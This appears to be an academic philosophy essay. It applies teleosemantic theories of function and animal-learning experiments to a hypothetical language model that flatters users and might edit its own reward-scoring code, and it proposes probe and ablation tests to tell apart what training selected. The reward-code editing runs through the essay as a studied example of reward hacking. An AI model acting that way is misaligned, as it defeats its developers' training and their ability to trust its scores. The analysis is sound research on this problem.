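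This is right about "hawks" and "predators", because detecting a hawk is not a step toward detecting a predator. It is less convincing about "hawks" and "sounds in that band", because the mice detect hawks by detecting the sound. Neander's later requirement of causal sensitivity also counts against "hawks", because the ears do not respond to a silent hawk.

### A mechanism that praises opinions

Suppose training left the model with a mechanism that detects an opinion in the user's message and produces praise. Its response function is to praise when a user states an opinion. The reward edit falls outside this function because scoring code is not a user's opinion and changing the code is not praise. By this criterion the edit is an accident, meaning that training did not select the mechanism to do it. The edit may still be harmful, and the model may make it whenever it has the chance.

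Neander's approach also leaves the stored score out of the description, because the mechanism does not respond to it, just as the frog's visual system does not respond to nutrition. The scoring code stores the score after the answer is complete, and only the training algorithm receives it, so the score cannot cause the answer it was given for. The approach therefore avoids the conclusion that everything a reward strengthened was selected for getting reward.

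This approach also rules out some contrived descriptions, such as "praising opinions until there is a scoring file to edit, and then editing it", which fits the training record perfectly. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with the invented color "grue". In Martinez's version, a thing is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before 2040, or else if it is blue. Neander answers that a visual system without some kind of calendar responds to green and not to grue. Likewise, a mechanism with no part that reacts to files is not responding to "an opinion or a file". If the network did have such a part, it would be only a by-product of training, which offered no files for it to react to.

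All this extends Neander's theory beyond its intended scope. Her book covers only perceptual states that do not involve concepts, leaving out the contents of thoughts, beliefs and desires. The 1995 rule is a better precedent for the hypothetical case because it concerns the functions of traits in general.

### Objections about error and benefit

On Neander's account, a frog that snaps at a pellet and swallows it has failed to get food but has made no perceptual error. She argues that the frog's state can still be wrong, contrary to philosophers who assumed that it must represent food or flies for error to be possible. A frog with damage to its thalamus, a part of the brain that helps process what it sees, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs. Its state then misrepresents something large as small.

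We can separate the model's failures in the same way. When the mechanism produces praise for the opinion of a user who dislikes praise, it does what training selected it to do, even though the answer scores only 3. It makes an error if it produces praise for someone who only asked for the time.

Another objection is that the account leaves out why the response was worth having. Small, dark, moving things matter to a frog only because they are usually food. Paul Pietroski imagines color-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives them a brain state that red things cause, and they enjoy it so much that they climb a hill each morning to see the red sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, so the mutation spreads. On Millikan's account, the state represents an absence of snorf, while on Neander's it represents red. Pietroski points out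 that the kimu would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag among them.

Price answers that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing red is. Neander replies to this sort of argument that the benefit explains why selection favored the response, but a science of perception has to describe what the system processes. The flag example supports her, since "red" predicts what the kimu will do and "no snorf here" does not.

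That reply works less well for behavior. Martinez observes that a gland can have the function of producing melatonin at night while the melatonin has the function of causing sleepiness, not of carrying information about the time. Similarly, the model's mechanism could have the function of responding to opinions while the praise it produces has the function of winning approval, or even of raising the score. Since the dispute is about what type of behavior the edit is, Neander's account settles it only if the mechanism behind a behavior determines its type.

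Martinez also doubts that causes are definite enough to make content definite. In some contexts it is reasonable to say that a toad responds to bugs by responding to how they look. Lettvin and colleagues described what they found in their 1959 frog experiments as "a system for detecting an accessible bug". If that is a good causal claim, then perhaps it is also a good causal claim that the model responds to people who want approval by responding to their opinions.

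### When the mechanism responds to scoring

The mechanism so far has been simple, but Neander's account does not require it to be. Suppose the developer had begun each training prompt with a note on whether the user would rate the answer or a program would count the sources it cited. Praise scored best after notes about the user, and long lists of citations scored best after notes about the program. The trained model now praises after the first kind of note and cites heavily after the second.

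At least two mechanisms could produce this behavior. One rigidly links notes about users to praise and notes about the program to citations. A reward edit is outside the function of both links. The other mechanism works out from the note which available response will score highest and produces it. It did this in every high-scoring answer, whether the result was praise or citations. If the model later has access to the scoring code and edits it, this mechanism again uses information about scoring to produce what scores highest. Its response function may then cover the edit.

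In that case, "satisfying the evaluator by any available means" describes what the mechanism itself contributes, and Neander's preference for the lowest level does not count against it. Information about scoring can affect the answer because it comes earlier, even though the score itself still comes too late.

It remains uncertain how far such a function extends to new cases. A chameleon has a mechanism for matching its skin to whatever it sits on, which Martinez counts as a response function. It seems natural for that function to include a color that no chameleon has ever sat on. On Neander's account, a system can acquire a function for a whole range of values at once, including new ones, if the relations among its inner states mirror the relations among the things they represent.

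Mendelovici and Bourget argue that this leaves the new cases indeterminate. They imagine a system with five states for representing acceleration. Selection has assigned the first state to zero, the second to accelerations up to 1 m/s², and the fifth to those above 5 m/s², but the third and fourth never occurred during selection. Neander allows the spacing to be uneven, so the third state could cover accelerations up to 2 m/s² or up to 4 m/s². A reward edit is a harder case because it doesn't lie between praise and citations on any scale.

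### Evidence about the mechanism

Since the two mechanisms give the same answers in training, judging the edit requires evidence about how the model works. As a counterpart of the red flag test, a developer could tell the model that praise will score zero and see whether it still praises opinions. If it does, its mechanism is probably responding to opinions. If it switches to whatever will now score highest, even something that training never rewarded, that suggests its mechanism responds to scoring. But a model might also stop praising because it treats the note as a request, so it would be better to put the information somewhere that does not look like an instruction, such as in a file about an earlier project.

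A developer can also find activity inside the network that distinguishes prompts with opinions from prompts without them, and suppress it, much as researchers damage a frog's thalamus to learn what it does. If the praise stops but the edits continue, another part of the network produces the edits, and the history of rewarded praise has little bearing on them. If both stop, they may share a mechanism, or they may just share something more basic, such as the ability to understand the prompt. The developer would therefore need to check that the model can still do unrelated tasks.

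The timing of the evidence matters because a mechanism's function depends on its history. A sensitivity to scoring that appeared only after training played no part in earning the rewards. Developers would therefore have to run these tests on copies of the model saved during training as well as on the finished model.

### Descriptions that are too narrow

Measuring what a mechanism can discriminate tends to make descriptions narrower. Martinez uses a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality, to make this point about the toad. If the prey P affects the neurons T only through the light L, then

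I(L; T) ≥ I(P; T),

where I is the amount of information that one variable carries about another. The neurons carry at least as much information about the light as about the prey. Similarly, a user's opinion reaches the model only through the words of the prompt, so the mechanism carries at least as much information about the words as about the opinion. Anyone who described its function by what it tracks best could end up with the exact wording of the training prompts. Neander's preference for the more distant cause is meant to prevent this.

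The narrowest descriptions cover only the exact inputs and outputs that earned reward. Under such a description, no first-time act could count as tampering. Suppose training had rewarded a model 50 times for changing the scoring code in one file, and the model then changed the scoring code in another. Training never rewarded a change to the second file, so this change too would count as an accident. The description "praising when a user states an opinion" is broader, since it covers praise in words the model has never used before, but it still leaves out the flatterer's edit.

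Winning's own proposal offers a way to stop before descriptions become this narrow. To recognize houses, a system has to be sensitive to what distinguishes them from other buildings and insensitive to whether they have four windows or five. Which details the system ignores does not depend on who is describing it. If the model with 50 rewarded edits reacts to scoring code in the same way wherever it is stored, the particular file is not part of the description, and the new edit belongs to the selected type. The flatterer's edit would belong with its praise on the same grounds only if, during training, its mechanism responded to information about scoring and was insensitive to whether it raised the score by praise or by something else.

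## Fixing the description by the outcome that kept the behavior going

Frogs have kept snapping at small, dark, moving things because many of those things were food. The philosophers Ruth Millikan and David Papineau describe a behavior by the outcome that kept it going, in this case getting food. They describe the state that guides the behavior by the condition under which the behavior succeeds. In the hypothetical case, flattery had several outcomes that kept it going, from the user's approval to the stored score. Millikan also explains how something that has never happened before can have a function, which the first-time edit would need to have.

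### Producers and consumers

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, illustrates the approach with vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. Monkeys that hear these calls run into trees, look up or look down, respectively. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkey that reacts is its consumer. For Papineau, the consumer's reaction determines what a call means. The eagle call means "eagle" because looking up helps when an eagle is near, and it would mean this even if clouds and airplanes triggered most of the calls. A call can be worth making even if it is usually false, because looking up needlessly does little harm, while missing an eagle can be fatal.

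The producer and the consumer can also be parts of one animal. Suppose a consumer responds to a state R with behavior B, and the consumer's function is to bring about an end E. R then represents the condition C that ensures B brings about E. In the frog, R is the state between eye and tongue, B is the snap, and E is a meal, so C is the presence of food. A pellet can cause R but isn't food, so a frog that snaps at one has made an error.

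A model that praises users for their opinions might work similarly, with one part of the network detecting opinions and another turning that signal into praise. If the behavior's end is the user's approval, the signal represents something like "this user will enjoy praise". It is then false whenever the user dislikes praise, whereas on Neander's account it is correct as long as the user has stated an opinion. If the end is a high stored score, the signal represents "praise will score well here". The approach therefore needs a way to choose the end.

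Millikan's theory, as Artiga describes it, relies on a Normal explanation, which is the main explanation of how a mechanism performed its function on the past occasions when it did so. The least detailed version leaves out background conditions such as gravity, and a state represents whatever this version must mention to explain the consumer's success. An explanation of how a dragonfly's muscles brought it to a mosquito has to mention the mosquito, but not the pattern of light on the dragonfly's retina, which mattered only because it produced the signal. In the model's case, this rules out the exact wording of the prompt, which would make the description too narrow. But it doesn't settle whether the description should mention approval or score, because both help explain why the praise persisted.

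### How general a function is

In *Biofunctions* (2021), Millikan proposes that we describe a function by the most general principle that explains how the item performs it. She calls this the descriptive generality requirement. Her example comes from Sober. After many generations in high heat, fruit flies develop thicker skins, which would also protect them from cold. Sober and Millikan both describe the function as insulation rather than protection from heat, because the skin limits the exchange of heat in either case. Likewise, she says, astronauts on the moon are not using the balance organs in their ears for anything new.

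This seems to support the wide description. Protection from cold never helped the flies' ancestors, yet it falls under the function of their skins. A defender of the wide description could compare the reward edit to protection from cold, and flattery to protection from heat.

But the skin keeps out heat and cold in the same way, whereas flattery raises the score by improving the user's opinion of the answer and the edit raises it without affecting that opinion. Flattery in a language that never came up in training would be a closer counterpart to the cold. The requirement broadens the description from particular phrases to all flattery, but extends it to the edit only if a single process in the model produced both.

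Millikan's example of an adding machine shows what such a process would be like. The machine may return 237 one time and 257,000 the next, but it does the same thing both times by producing the sum of the numbers someone entered. A list of separate functions, one for each pair of numbers, would miss what these cases share. She makes an exception for a machine that looks up its answers in a huge stored chart, because no general principle produces its sums. For that machine, the list is the right description. How general a function is therefore depends on how the machine works, not on which description is neater.

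### The chameleon's skin

Whether something is new also depends on how it is described. Polo Camacho and Symons, in *Millikan's biological explanation of mental representation*, point out that a coyote may have met rabbits before but never this one. A first-time reward edit is likewise new as a change to the scoring code, but not as a way of raising the score. Millikan's theory gives a reason to choose one description over another, because it lets a new item take its function from the mechanism that produced it.

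*In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) gives a rough version of her definition, under which an item can have a function in two ways. It may be a copy of earlier items and exist because they had a certain effect. Or an earlier device may have produced it as a means of performing the device's own function, in which case the item has a derived function.

Millikan's standard example is a chameleon. The mechanism that arranges the pigment in its skin has the function of making the skin match whatever the animal sits on. This function is relational, because it specifies a relation between skin and surface rather than a particular color. When the chameleon sits on something yellow, the mechanism is supposed to turn the skin yellow. The yellow skin then has the derived function of hiding the chameleon from predators, as matching skin always has. It has this function even if no chameleon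 has ever been that shade of yellow before.

The edit could acquire a function in the same way if training had built a suitable mechanism.

| Step | Chameleon | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Relational function of the mechanism | Make the skin match the surface | Find whatever raises the score here |
| Present circumstances | A yellow surface | Scoring code that the model can change |
| Job for the moment | Turn the skin yellow | Edit the code |
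| Derived function of the product | Hide the chameleon | Raise the stored score |

Learning can produce such functions too. In another of Millikan's examples, young sea otters learn to eat whatever their mothers eat. A pup whose mother eats sea urchins acquires a state with the derived function of making it collect and eat them, while a pup whose mother eats abalone acquires a state for eating abalone. Neither state needs its own selection history, because the learning mechanism already has one.

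Roloff, in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, states the conditions more exactly. The producer must have two functions, one of which yields the item, and it must perform the other by first performing that one. It must also have made the item in roughly the way that explains its past successes. Roloff adds that the first occurrence of a trait has no selected-effect function unless an already selected mechanism produced it.

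The first-time edit therefore has a derived function only if training selected a mechanism with a relational function such as "find whatever raises the score here". The edit would then be an ordinary product of that mechanism, just as yellow skin is an ordinary product of the chameleon's color-changing mechanism. If training produced only a mechanism that praises opinions, the edit has some other source and gets no function from the history of praise.

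### The first edit and the second

Garson and Papineau prefer to explain new functions by new episodes of selection. In their example, a synapse (connection between neurons) in a rat responded to red things and outlasted its rival because it led to food. Evolution need not have prepared rats for red things. The synapse also caused feeding on the first occasion, but this had not yet helped preserve it, so causing feeding was not yet its function.

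The first edit is like that first meal. No reward for editing came before it, so it has no function of its own on this account. Suppose the developer then resumes training while the model can still change files, and the first edit gives its answer a stored score of 10. The earlier average was 6.3, so the update has a weight of about +3.7 and makes editing more probable. If the model makes a second edit because of that update, the second edit has the function of raising the stored score, even if it changes exactly the same line of code as the first.

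The second edit gets its function from the update, not merely from following another edit. In the original case, the developer had finished training, so the model's hundredth edit would have no more of a selection history than its first and would still count as a first-time edit. Selection can also end soon after it begins. If the changed code stays in place and gives every later answer a 10, the average rises to 10 and every weight falls to zero. Training then favors no behavior, including editing, over any other.

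One reward may not be enough to give a behavior a function. Kingsbury (2008), in *Learning and Selection*, holds that a single round of sorting is not enough. Garson and Papineau agree that successive rounds explain complex traits such as the eye, but they are inclined to allow functions in simpler cases. Dark peppered moths, for example, went from a small fraction of the moths around Manchester in the 1840s to more than 90% by the 1890s. Many people would say that the dark wings had the function of camouflage, even if nothing more complex developed from them. But that change took many generations, so it gives only limited support for attributing a function after one update.

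Kingsbury also asks what is copied when an animal learns. A pigeon that gets food for pecking a button pecks it more often, but one peck does not seem to be a copy of another, since both come from the same state of the pigeon. Kingsbury replies that a mother's heart does not directly produce her child's heart either, and hearts are standard examples of traits with functions. Reward learning in pigeons may therefore be selection. By the same reasoning, a second edit could be a descendant of the first, since it resembles the first and exists because the first earned reward.

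Millikan's followers could reply that derived functions already cover what animals learn from reward, since evolution shaped the ability to learn this way. Garson and Papineau accept that evolution and reward learning usually give a behavior the same function, but they offer drug addiction as an exception. Food and other benefits normally trigger the release of dopamine, a chemical that strengthens the synapses involved in getting them. Some drugs trigger the release without the benefit. Garson and Papineau call this a "rogue" selection process that favors whatever releases dopamine. It usually favors the same behavior as the normal process, so nobody notices it until a drug makes the two favor different behaviors. They think drug-seeking acquires the function of obtaining the drug, and that this function does not derive from the normal process.

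The stored score has much the same role in training as dopamine has here, and an edit can raise the score without the user's approval. On Garson and Papineau's account, a second edit that raises it this way has performed its function.

Roloff disagrees with them about the drugs. Millikan's theory has to allow for what a mechanism produces under abnormal conditions, because otherwise a false belief would not count as a belief. Drug-seeking can therefore still have a derived function from the normal learning system, even though the dopamine came from an unusual source. The same argument could apply to training if the developer's purpose is treated as the source of the normal function. If that purpose was to produce answers that users like, a second edit would inherit the function of pleasing users but fail to perform it. It would then resemble a botched answer more than a successful capture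 of reward. The choice between these accounts matters because the historical criterion for tampering depends on whether training selected the behavior's type for earning reward without doing the task.

### Whether training selected the relation

A mechanism can be relational even if training didn't select it for being relational. If chameleons had only ever lived on one shade of brown, an animal that was always brown would hide as well as one that changed to match its surroundings, so selection would not favor the ability to match. Matching is an advantage only where surfaces differ in color.

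We can calculate a similar advantage for a model. Suppose four-fifths of users like praise and score it 8, while the rest score it 3. Every user gives an 8 to an answer that agrees with them without praising them. A policy that praises everyone averages 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.0. A policy that fits its answers to each user averages 8.0, so training favors it. If every user liked praise, both policies would average 8.0 and training would not favor either.

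In this example, the users varied but the scoring code was the same for everyone, so training selected a relation between the answer and the user's tastes. A policy that worked out what the code would reward had no advantage over one that worked out what the user would like. The relational function is therefore "find whatever this user likes", which covers a joke the model has never told before but not the reward edit.

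Training selects for attention to scoring only if the scoring method also varies, as it did when notes told the model whether a user or a program would judge the answer. Even then, the model might be using Millikan's stored chart, since two rigid links are enough for two methods. A chart becomes less plausible with hundreds of methods, some of which appear only once. A developer could check the training record for the model's first answer under each new method. If those answers already scored well, the model probably had a more general way of finding what each method rewarded, and this ability helped earn the rewards.

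The edit might still fall outside the function of such a mechanism. Millikan notes that some animals match their surroundings by moving to a place that matches them, and others probably do it by altering the area around their nests. The chameleon's pigment mechanism changes only its skin. A chameleon that smeared mud on a branch until the branch matched its skin would be just as well hidden, but not in the way the pigment mechanism helped its ancestors hide. Similarly, a model that learned to fit its answers to the scoring method changed its answers, whereas the edit changes the scoring method.

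Roloff's condition that the producer must work in roughly the usual way therefore counts against giving the edit a derived function. The condition would count less if the model had earned high scores by acting on the scoring process, for example by persuading users to rate its answers before checking them. The edit would then be a new way of doing something that training had already rewarded. But Millikan, whom Roloff quotes, requires the resemblance only "in some undefined degree". The theory does not specify how similar persuading a user and editing a file must be, so how broadly to describe the behavior remains an open question in this case.

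### Where the relevant outcome lies

Even without a relational mechanism, we can ask which outcome of the praise was its function. Millikan thinks that most biological traits have a series of functions, each helping to bring about the next, and that there is never a single correct one. On her view, praise could have the functions of pleasing the user, raising the rating and raising the stored score, so "getting reward" isn't ruled out.

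Papineau does try to stop at an earlier effect. He considers why the frog's state should represent "flying insect" and not "stomach filler" or "reproduction enhancer", since an insect that never reaches the stomach does the frog no good. His answer relies on specific functions. A part's specific function is the most immediate effect it is supposed to have, at the level of division where it first appears as a part. The heart's specific function is to pump blood, not to circulate oxygen, because the lungs may be at fault if oxygen fails to circulate. Similarly, the frog's prey-catching system has done its job once it has caught an insect, even if the frog cannot swallow. Papineau therefore settles on "flying insect", although the account he shares with Millikan is often used to support "food".

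Papineau had earlier thought that the frog's state was indeterminate, and he credits Neander's 1995 paper with changing his mind. But Neander used the same idea to conclude that the state represents a small, dark thing. Papineau thinks she went wrong by assuming that unhelpful surroundings alone cannot make a healthy frog misrepresent something.

The same disagreement arises over the model. Suppose a user enjoys an answer but a faulty program stores a score of 3. The fault lies in the program, not the model, so the model's specific function does not extend to the stored score. On Papineau's reasoning, that function is to win the user's approval, just as the frog's system is for catching the insect and not merely for moving the tongue. On Neander's, it is only to produce flattery. Both views exclude the reward edit from the model's function. Neither implies that all models trained by reward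 have the same function, since the specific function of a model trained on arithmetic is to give correct sums. These conclusions do not require defining reward as success itself.

The answer could be different for a model with something like a desire. Papineau treats desires as parts with specific functions of their own. A desire for water has performed its function when it gets water into the body, even if a stomach problem makes the water useless. If a frog acted on a desire for nutrients, its state would represent a source of nutrients. Papineau finds no good evidence of such desires in frogs. Separate channels of visual information guide their prey-catching, their avoidance of obstacles and their escape from threats, and damage to the visual system can affect one of these abilities without the others. But if training had produced a state in the model that directed many kinds of behavior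 toward a high stored score, that state's specific function could include producing a high score.

If the score and the approval always occurred together, it would still be hard to show that training had selected the state for pursuing the score and not the approval. One way to choose between them is Artiga's proposal that, when several properties help explain a consumer's success, the state represents the one that best explains why the others occur with it. For example, cystic fibrosis helps explain both lung inflammation and infertility, but neither explains cystic fibrosis. In the hypothetical case, the user's approval explains the high rating and the high score, but the score explains neither the approval nor the rating. The relevant outcome would then be approval, which the edit does not produce.

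Artiga developed this proposal to explain what states represent, so applying it to the function of a behavior extends it. This use of it also depends on how reliably the scoring code recorded users' ratings. If the code often stored high scores for answers that users disliked, approval would no longer explain the scores. A developer who has kept both the ratings and the stored scores can check how often they differed and which of the two the model's behavior came to follow.

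## Fixing the description by how the learner generalizes

A record of rewards lists what a learner has done, but an experimenter can also change the situation and see what the learner does next. Suppose that giving a rat food for pressing a lever with its left paw also makes it press more often with its right. The two movements then form one class for the rat's learning, even if someone describing the record would have listed them separately. On this view, a description of behavior is right if the actions it groups together change together when only some of them earn reward.

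The psychologist B. F. Skinner stated this as a rule in a 1935 paper (now in Chapter 34 of the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*), writing that no property validly defines a class "until its experimental reality has been demonstrated". He added that this excludes many common terms for behavior. "Flattering the user" and "satisfying the evaluator by any available means" are terms of that kind, and under Skinner's rule only an experiment on the learner could justify using either.

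### What earns reward and what reward produces

*A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension* (Nergaard and Holth, 2020) uses the psychologist Charles Catania's distinction between descriptive and functional classes. A descriptive class contains the responses that meet the condition the experimenter sets for reward. A functional class contains the responses that rewarding those responses actually produces, which the experimenter has to discover.

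In the hypothetical training run, the descriptive class consisted of the answers that scored 8. The functional class could be smaller, for example if the model learned to praise users only in English. It could also be larger, if the model began to flatter people who never rate its answers. The dispute about the reward edit is over whether the functional class includes it.

The two classes can differ even in a simple task. Reid trained rats to press levers in a fixed three-press sequence, then changed either the first press or the last. The rats learned the new sequence faster when the last press had changed. If they had learned the sequence as a single unit, which press changed should not have mattered. Reid rewarded whole sequences, but the rats learned something about the individual presses, especially those closest to the food.

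Catania also requires that responses become more frequent because of their consequences. Nergaard and Holth explain why an increase alone is not enough. An experimenter who rewards an animal for a faster heartbeat may well get one, but perhaps only because the animal moves around more, in which case the reward strengthened the movement. Similarly, if training in flattery made a model readier to act without instructions, for example, edits could become more common along with praise without belonging to the same class.

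### Turning right or going to the place

In the 1940s psychologists disagreed about what a rat learns when it finds its way to food. Clark Hull and his followers held that it learns to make certain movements in response to certain stimuli, while Edward Tolman and his followers held that it learns the layout of its surroundings and uses this knowledge to reach the food. Goodman (2021), in *Place vs. Response Learning*, describes how both sides tested their views in a plus-shaped maze.

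Suppose a rat always starts at the end of the north arm and finds food at the end of the west arm. It runs south to the crossing and turns right. After enough trials, it does this nearly every time. It may have learned to turn right, or it may have learned to go to that place, perhaps because the food is under a window. Both descriptions fit every trial. Tolman and his colleagues also considered that a rat might follow marks on the path, such as knotholes, but earlier work suggested that rats were poor at using them.

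Starting the rat from the south arm separates the two descriptions.

| Start | If the rat learned to turn right | If the rat learned the place |
|---|---|---|
| North, as in training | West arm | West arm |
| South, as a test | East arm | West arm |

This is a probe trial, a test in which two descriptions that agreed throughout training predict different behavior.

To reach the west arm from the south, the rat has to turn left, which has never brought it food in this maze. If it turns left because it has learned where the food is, that turn belongs to the same class as all its earlier right turns. A functional class can therefore include a response that has never earned reward. Similarly, a first-time reward edit might belong to the class of behavior that rewarding flattery produced. A defender of the wide description could not make this argument from the reward record alone.

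The comparison is limited because turning left instead of right is a small change in behavior. Tolman's laboratory also found that rats could work out shortcuts they had never used, which is a larger change, but a rat taking a shortcut still goes to the food. A rat that dragged the food cup to its own end of the maze would be closer to a model that edits its reward, and starting a rat from the opposite arm doesn't test whether it would do that.

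### Tolman's result and the opposite one

Tolman's group compared how fast rats learned two tasks. In both, the rats started sometimes from one arm of a maze and sometimes from the opposite arm. In the place task, the food stayed in one arm, so the correct turn depended on where the rat started. In the response task, the experimenters moved the food so that the same turn was always correct. The rats learned the place task much faster, and Tolman's group concluded that heading for the goal was "simpler and more primitive" than learning to turn right.

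Hugh Blodgett, a former student of Tolman, and his colleague McCutchan got the opposite result with the design with one start and one food location, which allows both solutions. Their maze stood in plain surroundings with a single landmark, a reflective disc ten inches across. For the probe trial they moved the disc to the other side of the room. Most of the rats still made their usual turn.

Blodgett and McCutchan counted any rat that followed the disc as having learned a place. But running toward a disc could be a simple response to a stimulus, the kind of learning Hull had in mind. The probe distinguished "turn right" from "follow the disc" but could not distinguish "follow the disc" from "go to the place". Any probe has this limitation, because it can only rule out descriptions that predict something the learner then fails to do. Later experimenters put many objects around the maze and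 moved the rat's starting point instead of the landmarks.

Experiments at other laboratories did not settle the dispute. Rats tended to learn places when there was plenty to see around the maze, and turns when there was little. Trials 30 seconds apart helped them learn places, while trials 15 to 30 minutes apart helped them learn turns. Later experiments found that stress, such as the smell of a predator, favored turning. In 1957 the psychologist Frank Restle concluded that rats use whatever relevant cues they have, and are by nature neither place learners nor response learners. He thought that further experiments to prove otherwise "would be fruitless".

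Given Restle's conclusion, a general answer is unlikely for trained models either. "Models trained by reward learn to seek reward" and "models trained by reward learn particular habits" have the same form as the claims Restle rejected. What a model learned from the 800 answers could depend on how long training lasted, how varied the prompts were and what information they contained.

### The same rats after more training

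The length of training alone can reverse the result. In *Inactivation of Hippocampus or Caudate-Nucleus with Lidocaine Differentially Affects Expression of Place*, Packard and McGaugh (1996) trained rats from one start arm for 14 days, with one probe trial on Day 8, after 28 training trials, and another on Day 16, after 56. Three minutes before each probe, they injected either salt water or lidocaine, an anesthetic that temporarily silences brain tissue, into the hippocampus, which researchers link to memory for places, or the caudate nucleus, which they link to habits.

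| Injection | Probe on Day 8 | Probe on Day 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Salt water | Went to the place | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the hippocampus | No preference | Made the usual turn |
| Lidocaine in the caudate nucleus | Went to the place | Went to the place |

The rats that received salt water switched from going to the place to making the turn, although the same behavior had earned food in the same maze throughout. A description based on the reward record would have been the same on both days.

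On Day 16, rats with a silenced caudate nucleus went to the place where the food had been. They had kept what they learned in the first week, though untreated rats no longer showed it. So a rat can have two dispositions that fit its training equally well, and an ordinary probe reveals only the one in control at the time. A developer who probes a model once and finds only flattery has therefore not ruled out that the model also learned something broader.

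Whether rats first go to the place or make the usual turn depends on the reward. In *Immediate Response Strategy and Shift to Place Strategy in Submerged T-Maze*, Asem and Holland used one maze for two experiments. When the reward was sugar pellets, 12 of 16 rats went to the place on their first probe and 13 of 16 made the usual turn on their last, much as Packard and McGaugh had found. When the maze was full of water and the reward was a hidden platform, the order reversed. After only four training trials, 8 of 10 rats in one group and 8 of 12 in another made the usual turn, and by the end 21 of 24 went to the place. The swimming rats took about as long to finish a probe late in the experiment as early on, so an observer could not have detected the change from their speed.

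Two tests of the same animals can also give conflicting results. Goodman describes an experiment in which researchers trained mice until they relied on the turn, then made the food unattractive by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea. From the usual start, the mice still ran to the food location, which suggests a habit that no longer depended on wanting the food. But when they started from the opposite arm, the mice that had learned to dislike the food were less likely to make the usual turn. Whether the turn counts as a fixed habit therefore depends partly on where the mice start during the test.

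### Rewarding variety

Going to the west arm can involve a right or left turn, but satisfying an evaluator by any available means could involve almost anything, including things the learner has never tried. The closest parallel in animal research is a dispute about whether reward can strengthen variation in behavior. "Doing something different" resembles the wide description because it names no particular movement and can cover entirely new ones.

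The psychologist Schwartz thought that reward could not produce novelty. His pigeons pecked two keys to move a light from the top left corner of a five-by-five grid to the bottom right. One key moved the light right and the other moved it down, so a bird had to peck each key exactly four times. There are 70 possible orders, but the birds settled into repetitive patterns, even in an experiment that required them to vary the order.

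Page and Neuringer suspected that the limit of four pecks per key had caused this, because a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. In 1985 they reported experiments in which a pigeon could peck the two keys eight times in any order, which allows 2⁸ = 256 sequences. Under the main rule, a sequence earned food only if it differed from each of the previous five. Pigeons earned significantly more of the available food without the limit than with it. In another experiment, they increased the number of earlier sequences that a new one had to differ from. The share of different sequences grew as this number rose from 5 to 25, then fell slightly at 50.

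A bird might vary because food comes irregularly. Researchers test this with a yoked control, in which a bird receives food on the same trials as it or another bird did in an earlier session, whatever it now pecks. Birds in this condition were free to vary but repeated themselves much more than when food depended on varying. Page and Neuringer concluded that variability is a dimension of behavior that reward can strengthen directly, like the force or rate of a peck. Neuringer says in *Reinforced Variability in Animals and People* that rewarding variation can produce behavior so diverse that it sometimes approaches a random process.

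### Variety without a class of varying

Machado, Barba, and Nergaard and Holth offer another explanation, in which reward acts only on specific responses. It relies on extinction, the weakening of a response that no longer earns reward. Extinction tends to make animals try other things. Under Page and Neuringer's rule, a sequence that has just earned food cannot earn it again until the bird has produced several others. When the bird repeats the sequence, it gets nothing, so that sequence weakens and the bird tries another, which earns food and grows stronger. The bird's behavior becomes varied, although nothing in this process rewards variety itself.

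The replicator equation, which earlier described the spread of praise, shows how this works with two responses. Let p be the share of pecks on the left key. Suppose a left peck earns food with probability 1 − p and a right peck with probability p, so that whichever key the bird uses more pays less. The average is 2p(1 − p), and

dp/dt = p[(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p)] = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p).

Left pecks increase when they make up less than half the total and decrease when they make up more, so the bird comes to use both keys equally. When Machado tried a rule of this kind on pigeons, they came to alternate strictly between left and right, so their pecking was balanced but every peck was predictable.

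The usual measure of variety, called U, does not detect the difference. If pᵢ is the share of trials on which a bird produces sequence i, and there are n possible sequences, then

U = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ n.

U is 0 if the bird always produces the same sequence and 1 if it produces all of them equally often. Four pecks on two keys allow 16 sequences, and a bird that kept cycling through all 16 in the same order would score 1. Barba adds that experimenters define the descriptive class by one property, such as differing from the last five sequences, and then measure the functional class by another, such as U. They have therefore not shown that the two classes match.

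A model could acquire variety in the same way. Suppose a developer scores an answer 8 if it differs from the model's last five answers to the same prompt, and 5 otherwise. The model cannot see those earlier answers. If the model gives an answer with probability p, the chance that it differs from the last five is (1 − p)⁵, so its average score is 5 + 3(1 − p)⁵. An answer the model gives half the time averages about 5.1, while one it gives a tenth of the time averages about 6.8. Training would make the model's answers more varied, but nothing inside the model would be responding to whether an answer is new.

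### Evidence on each side

The yoked control does not rule out this explanation. A yoked bird can repeat one sequence indefinitely and still receive food, so no particular sequence undergoes lasting extinction. Nergaard and Holth accept that the control rules out irregular food as the main cause of the variety, but not that it rules out extinction.

Neuringer's own results also show reward acting on specific sequences. When a sequence of four responses earned food, the animal was more likely to repeat the whole sequence immediately, and when it earned nothing, less likely. If the food strengthened varying, we would not expect the animal to repeat the sequence that had just earned it.

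Varying also reacts differently from other rewarded behavior. A delay before food usually weakens what an animal has learned, but it has little effect on varying. Alcohol disrupts learned repetition but leaves varying mostly intact. Morris required pigeons to produce a sequence of four pecks that differed from the previous two. Fewer than 32% of sequences met the rule when the birds could peck freely, but about 75% did when the keys went dark for two seconds after each peck. Random pecking would have succeeded about 88% of the time, so the pause made the birds' pecking more random, perhaps by making it harder to repeat a pattern.

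Birds meet the rule more easily with longer sequences. Nergaard and Holth count this as another oddity, since longer sequences are normally harder to learn. But it is weaker evidence than it seems, because random pecking also does better with longer sequences. If a sequence must differ from the previous five, random pecking succeeds about 72% of the time with four pecks, 92% with six and 98% with eight. The improvement would therefore be expected if birds have something like an inborn random generator, as Page and Neuringer proposed. It also fits the extinction account, in which a pattern disappears sooner if it is hard to repeat.

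A more serious difficulty for the extinction account is that pigeons have occasionally earned food on every trial of a session, which leaves no failures for extinction to act on. Nergaard and Holth answer that birds under an easy rule can learn a fixed cycle of sequences. Pigeons in another study did this when each four-peck sequence had to differ from the last one or the last five, but not when it had to differ from the last ten. Nergaard and Holth also point to Machado's suggestion that birds adjust only how often they switch keys.

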